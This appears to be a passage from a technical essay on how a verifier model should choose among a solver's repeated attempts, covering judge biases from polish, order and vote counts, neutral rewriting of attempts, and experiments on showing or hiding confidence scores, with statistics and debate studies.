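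Another reason to keep attempts about equally long is to prevent any one from dominating the context. *ParaThinker* (2025) attributes the success of one stopping rule to this effect of equal lengths. Cutting every attempt to the same length could remove a decisive step, so summarizing the attempts is a safer way to even out their lengths.

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of polish by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers without the statements, 39.2% with them at the end, and 18.4% with them at the start. Making all four statements false changed the rates much less than inserting them did, to 36.2% at the end and 23.4% at the start, so for this judge the interruption mattered more than the errors.

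Some of this penalty is reasonable, because an attempt that digresses into astronomy may have other faults. But clumsy cleaning could also incur the penalty, so the designer should clean every attempt the same way, including those with no hedges to remove.

The verifier's instructions can also encourage it to favor polished solutions. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had a model compare up to 16 solutions in one prompt. After eliminating solutions with clear errors, the model was instructed to compare the rest on criteria that included clarity and sophistication, neither of which makes an answer more correct.

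### Repeated answers, order and earlier attempts

If the verifier sees every attempt, it can count the votes. The count is often strong evidence, as the success rates for answers with one, two and three votes showed, but the verifier may weigh it wrongly. Wang and colleagues falsely told five judges that most people favored the wrong option. Average accuracy fell by 17 to 38 points on four sets of human preferences, but by no more than 4 points on four sets of factual questions. Popularity may therefore be less likely to mislead the verifier when it can work out the answer.

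GenSelect supports this. Its prompt includes duplicates and an instruction to group solutions by final answer. Even so, QwQ-32B beat a majority vote when it judged its own solutions this way, scoring 73.4% compared with 68.4% on 256 competition problems with 64 attempts each.

The better reason to merge duplicates is to leave the vote to a formula. If the verifier has already considered the vote count, the formula counts the same evidence twice. The drawback of merging is that one solution has to represent all the attempts that reached the same answer. If two attempts reach the right answer and only one has sound reasoning, a random choice will show the verifier the flawed one half the time. When the verifier rejects every solution, it may be worth showing it a second solution for each answer.

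The order of independent attempts carries no information about correctness unless the designer puts it there. Sorting answers by votes reveals the majority answer. Listing them in the order they first appeared also does so, but less reliably. In a 3–1 vote, the majority answer comes first three quarters of the time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most language models had little preference for early positions when the order was random and there were no popularity counts. When popularity set the order, the researchers could not fully separate the effect of position from that of the counts.

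Some judges strongly prefer responses in a particular position. On one of Wang and colleagues' preference sets, DeepSeek-V3 chose the better response 39% of the time when it came first and 93% when it came second. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found the opposite preference in long lists, with models increasingly choosing early items as the list grew. Reversing the index numbers did not remove the pattern, so relabeling attempts is no substitute for shuffling them.

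Shuffling the attempts once makes the order bias random but doesn't remove it from any single verdict. Toshniwal and colleagues repeated the whole selection eight times and took a vote, which raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%. In their final tests they used 32 runs, each with a new random order. Repetition also averages out other random variation, so not all of the gain comes from reducing order bias.

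*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the grading criteria also changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases, even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge overall. A designer comparing two versions of the attempts should keep the criteria in the same order for both.

References to earlier attempts can reveal votes, order and doubt. They are likely in Cao and colleagues' harness, because the retry prompt asks the solver to address the reasons for its earlier doubts. A sentence like "My last two answers were both $26, but I wasn't convinced" can be removed with little loss. "The $26 answer leaves out the baking eggs" should stay, because the verifier can check that argument. Independent attempts avoid the problem but lose the benefit of directed retries.

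### How much reasoning to show

Showing only the answers would remove every cue in the reasoning. Tu and colleagues tested this with 500 factual questions, 23.2% of which Qwen3-8B had answered correctly. Each judge accepted or rejected each answer, first without the reasoning and then with it. The acceptance rates and likelihood ratios below are calculated from their published figures.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Likelihood ratio, answer only | Likelihood ratio, with reasoning |
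|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Reasoning made Qwen3-8B's approval almost useless as a sign that an answer was right, but more than doubled the usefulness of Claude's. Claude also rejected many more right answers, but selection can still work if the judge rejects wrong answers even more often.

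A judge's overall agreement with the truth can rise even as it gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also led the judge to approve nearly everything. The judge accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12, and its likelihood ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.2.

Reasoning can sway strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges accepted more answers after reading it. But Tu and colleagues required an immediate verdict, so the judges couldn't reason first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that judges that do so depend less on cues such as length and order, so a verifier allowed to reason might do better than these figures suggest.

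For agents that search the web, the record of what they did matters more than their thoughts about it. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran eight attempts at each task and had the same model combine them. The model could write a new answer, so it was not strictly a selector. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

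| What the model could read | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| A summary of each attempt | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| Searchable record, without thinking | 45.1 | 54.6 | 57.3 |
| Searchable record, with thinking | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Hiding the written thinking lowered the weakest model's score by 2.8 points and barely changed the strongest model's. Summaries did worst on average, mainly because they lost detail needed for long reports. They added 41% to the cost of the attempts, compared with 5.7% for the searchable record. *Gaming the Judge* found a larger drop on its web tasks, where removing the reasoning reduced judges' recognition of successful attempts by up to 13 points.

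Lee and colleagues' results show why a designer should keep the confidence score even when the verifier doesn't see it. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, returning the attempt with the highest stated confidence scored 51.3%, 58.7% and 70.7% with the three models, while a majority vote scored 32.7%, 47.3% and 60.7%. A solver that has found a page matching every clue may have good reason to be confident, unlike one that has overlooked a condition in a math problem.

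In mathematics, summaries seem to lose less. Toshniwal and colleagues report that early tests found no significant benefit from using complete reasoning instead of summaries, though they give no figures. A solver's own summary may be too short to judge. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) found that some contained little more than the final answer. The team had another model write four new summaries of each solution and discarded any summary whose answer differed from the solution's.

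Sometimes the designer can't give the verifier a model's full reasoning, because some companies provide only a brief summary of it. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Even complete visible reasoning may omit part of what the model did to reach its answer.

### Rewriting an attempt in neutral wording

A neutral rewrite keeps an attempt's steps and removes its tone. EMBER and *Gaming the Judge* both changed verdicts by adding tone, which suggests that removing it could help. Neither tested whether a verifier picks better from neutral rewrites, so a designer should compare the verifier's accuracy on original and rewritten attempts before adopting this step.

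The summarizing prompt in *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) is a useful model. It asks for the outcome of one block of reasoning, stated directly, and bans introductory phrases. A rewriting prompt for a verifier would need to keep more, including every calculation, assumption and specific check. Here is how it might treat a retry at the egg problem:

| Original | Cleaned |
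|---|---|
| My first answer was $26, but I doubted it, so I'll start again. | (deleted) |
| I'm not sure whether the baking eggs come from the same 16, but I'll assume so. | Assumes the baking eggs come from the same 16. |
| Clearly, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remain. | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remain. |
| 9 × 2 = 18, so she earns $18. | 9 × 2 = 18. |
| Let me check: 3 + 4 + 9 = 16, so no egg is missing. | Check: 3 + 4 + 9 = 16. |
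| I've gone over this twice and I'm 90% sure. | (deleted) |
| Answer: $18. Confidence: 0.90. | Answer: $18. |

The main risk is that the rewriting model corrects the attempt. Given 16 − 3 = 13, it might also subtract the baking eggs that the solver left out, and the verifier would then judge work that the solver never did. Checking that the final answer is unchanged catches some of these cases. A program can also compare the equations before and after the rewrite. The rewriting model should see one attempt at a time, without its score, so that it has less opportunity to make the attempts agree.

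### An input format

The system can store everything it knows about the attempts in a private record and build the verifier's input from part of that record. With the four original egg attempts, for example, it would randomly pick one of the two that answered $26 to represent that answer, then clean and shuffle the three remaining texts.

| Number shown | Reasoning shown | Answer shown | Attempts, in the record | Votes, in the record | Confidence, in the record |
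|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 − 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 24 | $24 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | $18 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26 | $26 | 1 and 4 | 2 | 0.95 and 0.85 |

The verifier receives the problem and the first three columns, with the number, reasoning and answer in separate fields. The instructions should say that at most one answer is right and that all of them may be wrong, as Agrawal and colleagues' prompt does. That prompt also requires quotations from the problem itself, because a solution's restatement may already contain the mistake. If the verifier can open files or run code, the record has to be kept where the verifier can't access it.

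The verifier returns a number or "none". If it returns 2, the program looks up attempt 3 and copies its answer, $18. A verifier that chooses by number can't combine attempts, but *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites evidence that models asked to write a combined answer often just copy one of the attempts. Choosing by number also makes training easier, since developers can grade every possible choice in advance.

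The program also needs a default for when the verifier returns "none" or an invalid number. Cao and colleagues' harness queries the verifier up to three times and then uses the most recent attempt. The majority answer is probably a better default, since always taking the last of four attempts did worse in their ablation than making only one attempt.

The designer can check for remaining leaks by giving another model two cleaned attempts and asking which one had the higher confidence score. Both should be wrong attempts at the same problem, so that the model can't simply pick the right answer. If it guesses correctly much more than half the time, the text still carries information about the score. The source may be a phrase the cleaning missed or a visible flaw that also lowered the solver's confidence. The designer should remove the phrase but keep the flaw, because the verifier needs to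 see it.

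## Compare showing and hiding on the same attempts

To decide whether a particular system should show or hide confidence scores, the designer can have the verifier pick from the same attempts twice, once with the solver's real scores and once without. No published study appears to have run this test on independent attempts by one solver. The closest evidence comes from debates, in which several models read one another's answers and then revise their own.

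### Four arms on one pool

The solver first makes all its attempts and states its confidence in each. Every arm then uses this stored pool, as in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of selectors, so no arm benefits from luckier sampling. All arms also use the same cleaned text, because the original wording could reveal the scores in the arm that hides them.

| Arm | What the verifier reads | How the system chooses |
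|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Reasoning and answers | Verifier's highest rating |
| Shown | The same, plus each attempt's real score | Verifier's highest rating |
| Shuffled | The same, with the scores randomly reassigned among that problem's attempts | Verifier's highest rating |
| Formula | Reasoning and answers | A fitted formula combines the verifier's ratings with the hidden scores |

Comparing the shown and hidden arms shows whether hiding the scores improves accuracy, and the other two arms help explain the result. Suppose accuracy is 80% with hidden scores, 77% with shuffled scores, 79% with real scores and 81% with the formula. Shuffled scores carry no information about which attempt is right, so the drop from 80% to 77% is the effect of showing this verifier uninformative numbers. The rise from 77% to 79% shows that the verifier benefits somewhat from real scores. The formula's 81% suggests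 that the scores are useful but this verifier uses them badly.

The shuffling has to be random, so with two attempts it leaves the scores in place half the time. Always swapping the scores would make them misleading whenever the real ones were right, which is closer to the planted-score tests. If all attempts at a problem have the same score, shuffling changes nothing, so the designer should report how often that happens.

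### Combining the score with the verdict

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, use a formula that could serve in the fourth arm. They apply it to checks of medical images, not to solver confidence. Each candidate starts with a score based on its share of the vote, converted to log-odds. A check that supports the candidate adds a weight, and a check that contradicts it subtracts the same weight:

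weight = ln(κ / (1 − κ))

Here κ measures how well that kind of check separates right candidates from wrong ones. A check has zero weight at κ = 0.5 and negative weight below that.

In the original egg problem, $26 has half the votes, for log-odds of 0, and $18 has a quarter, for −1.10. Suppose the verifier prefers $18 and its κ is 0.8, which gives a weight of 1.39. Adding this weight to $18 and subtracting it from $26 gives scores of 0.29 and −1.39. The solver was more confident in $26, but if κ for confidence is 0.6, its weight is 0.41, less than a third of the verifier's. The final scores are −0.12 for $18 and −0.98 for $26, so $18 wins.

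Adding weights this way counts overlapping evidence twice, for instance if fluent writing raises both the solver's confidence and the verifier's rating. Fitting all the weights together, on separate problems with known answers, reduces this error:

score = b₁ × verifier's rating + b₂ × confidence + b₃ × votes

The fit should compare answers to the same problem, so that confidence gets no weight just for being higher on easy problems. A regression pooled over many problems suits a different task, deciding whether to trust an answer already chosen. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted such a regression to seven signals, including the vote share, agreement with a verifier and the length of the attempts. Of 100 answers chosen by vote, 62 were right. Of the 50 that the regression ranked highest, 47 were right. The researchers fitted and tested the regression on the same 100 problems by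 cross-validation, so the result needs confirmation on new ones.

The formula arm also needs its own control, the same formula refitted without confidence. Otherwise a gain over the hidden arm could come entirely from the votes.

### Fixes, breaks and sample size

A fix is a problem that the system gets wrong with hidden scores and right with visible ones. A break is the reverse. Showing the scores changes accuracy by the number of fixes minus the number of breaks, divided by the number of problems. Reporting both counts shows whether a small difference means that the scores rarely change the result or that they help and harm about equally often.

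McNemar's exact test uses only the problems on which the two arms differ and computes how often fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly. With 20 fixes and 10 breaks, the probability is 0.10, so chance remains a plausible explanation. With 40 and 20, it is about 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues' structured verifier made 148 fixes and 4 breaks compared with the majority vote, a split far too uneven to attribute to chance.

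The effect of showing confidence is likely to be much smaller. If *p* is the expected share of fixes among the problems on which the arms differ, the number of such problems needed is roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With two fixes for every break, *p* is 2/3. The numerator is 0.98 + 0.40, or 1.38, and dividing it by 0.167 gives about 8.3. Squaring that gives about 68, so the test needs about 70 problems on which the arms differ. If they differ on 5% of all problems, the test needs about 1,400 problems in total.

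| Fixes to breaks | Differing problems needed | Total if arms differ on 5% | Total if arms differ on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 29 | 580 | 190 |
| 2 to 1 | 70 | 1,400 | 470 |
| 3 to 2 | 194 | 3,900 | 1,300 |

If outcomes differ on 5% of problems, a 2-to-1 split changes accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. A test with 100 problems, like Cao and colleagues' ablation, would contain about five such problems. Even if all five were fixes, coin flips would produce a split this uneven with probability 0.06, so the result could not be significant at the 5% level.

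The designer can skip the verifier on problems where all attempts agree or none is right, because the arms can't differ in accuracy there. All four attempts agreed on 74% of Agrawal and colleagues' GSM8K problems, so a 1,400-problem test on a similar set would need the verifier on at most about 360 problems.

Random variation in the verifier's choices increases the number of problems needed. Suppose it changes the result on another 5% of problems, equally often in each direction. The arms then differ on 10% of problems, but the split falls from 2:1 to about 1.4:1, and the number of problems needed rises to about 2,800. Running the hidden arm twice measures this variation, and averaging several ratings per attempt reduces it.

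### Is the verifier selecting or solving?

A strong verifier can find the right answer by solving the problem itself, without using the attempts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about long videos, introduced two controls for this. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model also processed the video and picked an answer.

The first control runs the same verifier without the attempts. The Selection Increment is the verifier's accuracy with the attempts minus its accuracy without them. The second control counts a correct answer only if it appears among the eight attempts, since a verifier asked to choose sometimes returns an answer of its own.

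| Benchmark and verifier | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Verifier with attempts | Counting only answers from the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| MLVU-Test, Muse Spark 1.1 | 73.2% | 68.3% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| VRBench, Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.9% | 32.5% | 51.8% | not reported |

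On TempCompass, Muse beat the vote by eight points, but about half of that lead came from right answers that were in none of the attempts. Muse did slightly better without seeing the attempts, so a designer would do better to give it only the question. For Phi, by contrast, the attempts raised accuracy by 19 points, yet it still finished seven points below the vote. A large Selection Increment can therefore simply mean that the verifier is poor at answering the questions on its own.

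GPT-5.6 Sol's three-point lead on Video-Holmes fell to 1.8 points when only answers from the attempts counted, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On VRBench, where the vote was right 91% of the time, no verifier improved on it.

The verifier's accuracy without the attempts is the same whether confidence is shown or hidden, so it cancels out of the comparison. Measuring it still shows whether the system needs the attempts at all. It can also explain a null result, since a verifier that solves most of the problems itself has little use for the solver's confidence. Requiring the verifier to choose an attempt by number makes the second control unnecessary.

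In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) ran a similar control on 60 competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B either read four earlier attempts and then wrote an answer, or solved the problem from scratch.

| Right attempts among the four | After reading the attempts | Fresh solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
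| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Reading four wrong attempts made the model less accurate than starting over. Some of the harm may not come from what those attempts contained. When Farmanfarmaian replaced them with solutions to unrelated problems, accuracy was also 16 points below that of a fresh solution. Like shuffled scores, this control separates the effect of the information from the effect of having more text in the prompt.

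The experiment used 472 sets of attempts, but attempts at the same problem are related, so Farmanfarmaian tested the differences problem by problem. For sets with no right attempt, only about 20 problems showed any difference, and the result narrowly met the corrected significance threshold. The gain from reading a single right attempt was not significant.

The measured benefit of showing the reasoning as well as the answers also depended on which answer the scorer took from each response. When at least two attempts were right, the benefit seemed to be 16 points if the scorer took the first answer, but less than one point if it took the last. A model may mention an attempt's answer before giving its own, and it may do so more often in one arm than another.

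### Confidence shared in debate

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that some debate systems show each model's confidence to the other models or to an aggregator, while others use it only to decide whether to hold a debate. Four studies of systems that show confidence include a comparison without it.

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) had two different models debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one model to state their confidence and use each other's. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) used copies of one model without such training and put scores computed from token probabilities in the prompt. The table averages accuracy over each study's benchmarks.

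| Study | Debaters | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Hooi | GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 70.7% | 74.5% |
| Lin and Hooi | GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four copies of one small model, average of four models | 62.1% | 62.2% |
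| Yoffe and colleagues | Three copies of Mistral-7B | 53% | 54% |
| Yoffe and colleagues | Three copies of Llama-3-8B | 63% | 63% |

The gains are largest when the debaters are different models. Part of Lin and Hooi's gain could come from their final decision rule. When the two debaters still disagreed, the system without confidence picked one of their answers at random, while the system with confidence picked the more confident debater's answer. But each debater's own final answers also improved in all 16 comparisons, by 3.3 points on average, and the decision rule can't explain that.

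The prompt may explain some of it. It told debaters to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION to these confidence scores" and to look harder at low-confidence answers, so they may have checked one another's work more carefully. The scores were also more informative than a single solver's scores usually are. In first-round disagreements with unequal scores, the model that was right had the higher score 58% to 85% of the time, compared with 54% to 60% in the published measurements of stated confidence within problems. Unlike a single solver's scores, scores from two models can show which one knows the subject better.

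Lin and Hooi rescaled each model's stated confidence to match its measured accuracy. The raw scores also helped in seven of eight settings. When one solver makes all the attempts, rescaling could change how much a verifier trusts the scores, but it could not change their order.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison is closer to the choice between showing and hiding, since all debaters are copies of one model. The control group was trained to pick the best answer but got no reward for accurate confidence. The group that shared confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though the average gain was only 1.6 points. The groups differed in their training as well as in what they read, so some of the gain may come from the extra reward. The result is most relevant to designers who can train their verifier.

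The debate studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Yoffe and colleagues come closest to the missing experiment. In the first round, one model makes independent attempts as the different debaters, then reads those answers with or without confidence scores. Real scores made almost no difference on average. In Nguyen and colleagues' main setup, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.1. A majority vote over the first-round answers averaged 63.3%, better than debating with or without scores. In a second setup, where each debater read only some of the others' answers, scores added 0.8 points. But debaters can write new answers, and the scores came from token probabilities, so neither study shows how a separate verifier would respond to stated confidence.

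Scores collected after a debate has begun are less useful for such a test. In debates between copies of one model, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with being right. Answers with confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, less often than those with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

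Yoffe and colleagues also tested perfect scores, giving every right answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1. With these scores in the prompt, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose only from 53% to 57%, and Llama-3-8B's from 63% to 67%. When the researchers instead changed the models' attention weights to favor text from the higher-scored debaters, accuracy reached 67% and 72%. Simply picking any answer marked 10 would have been right on every question that at least one debater had solved.
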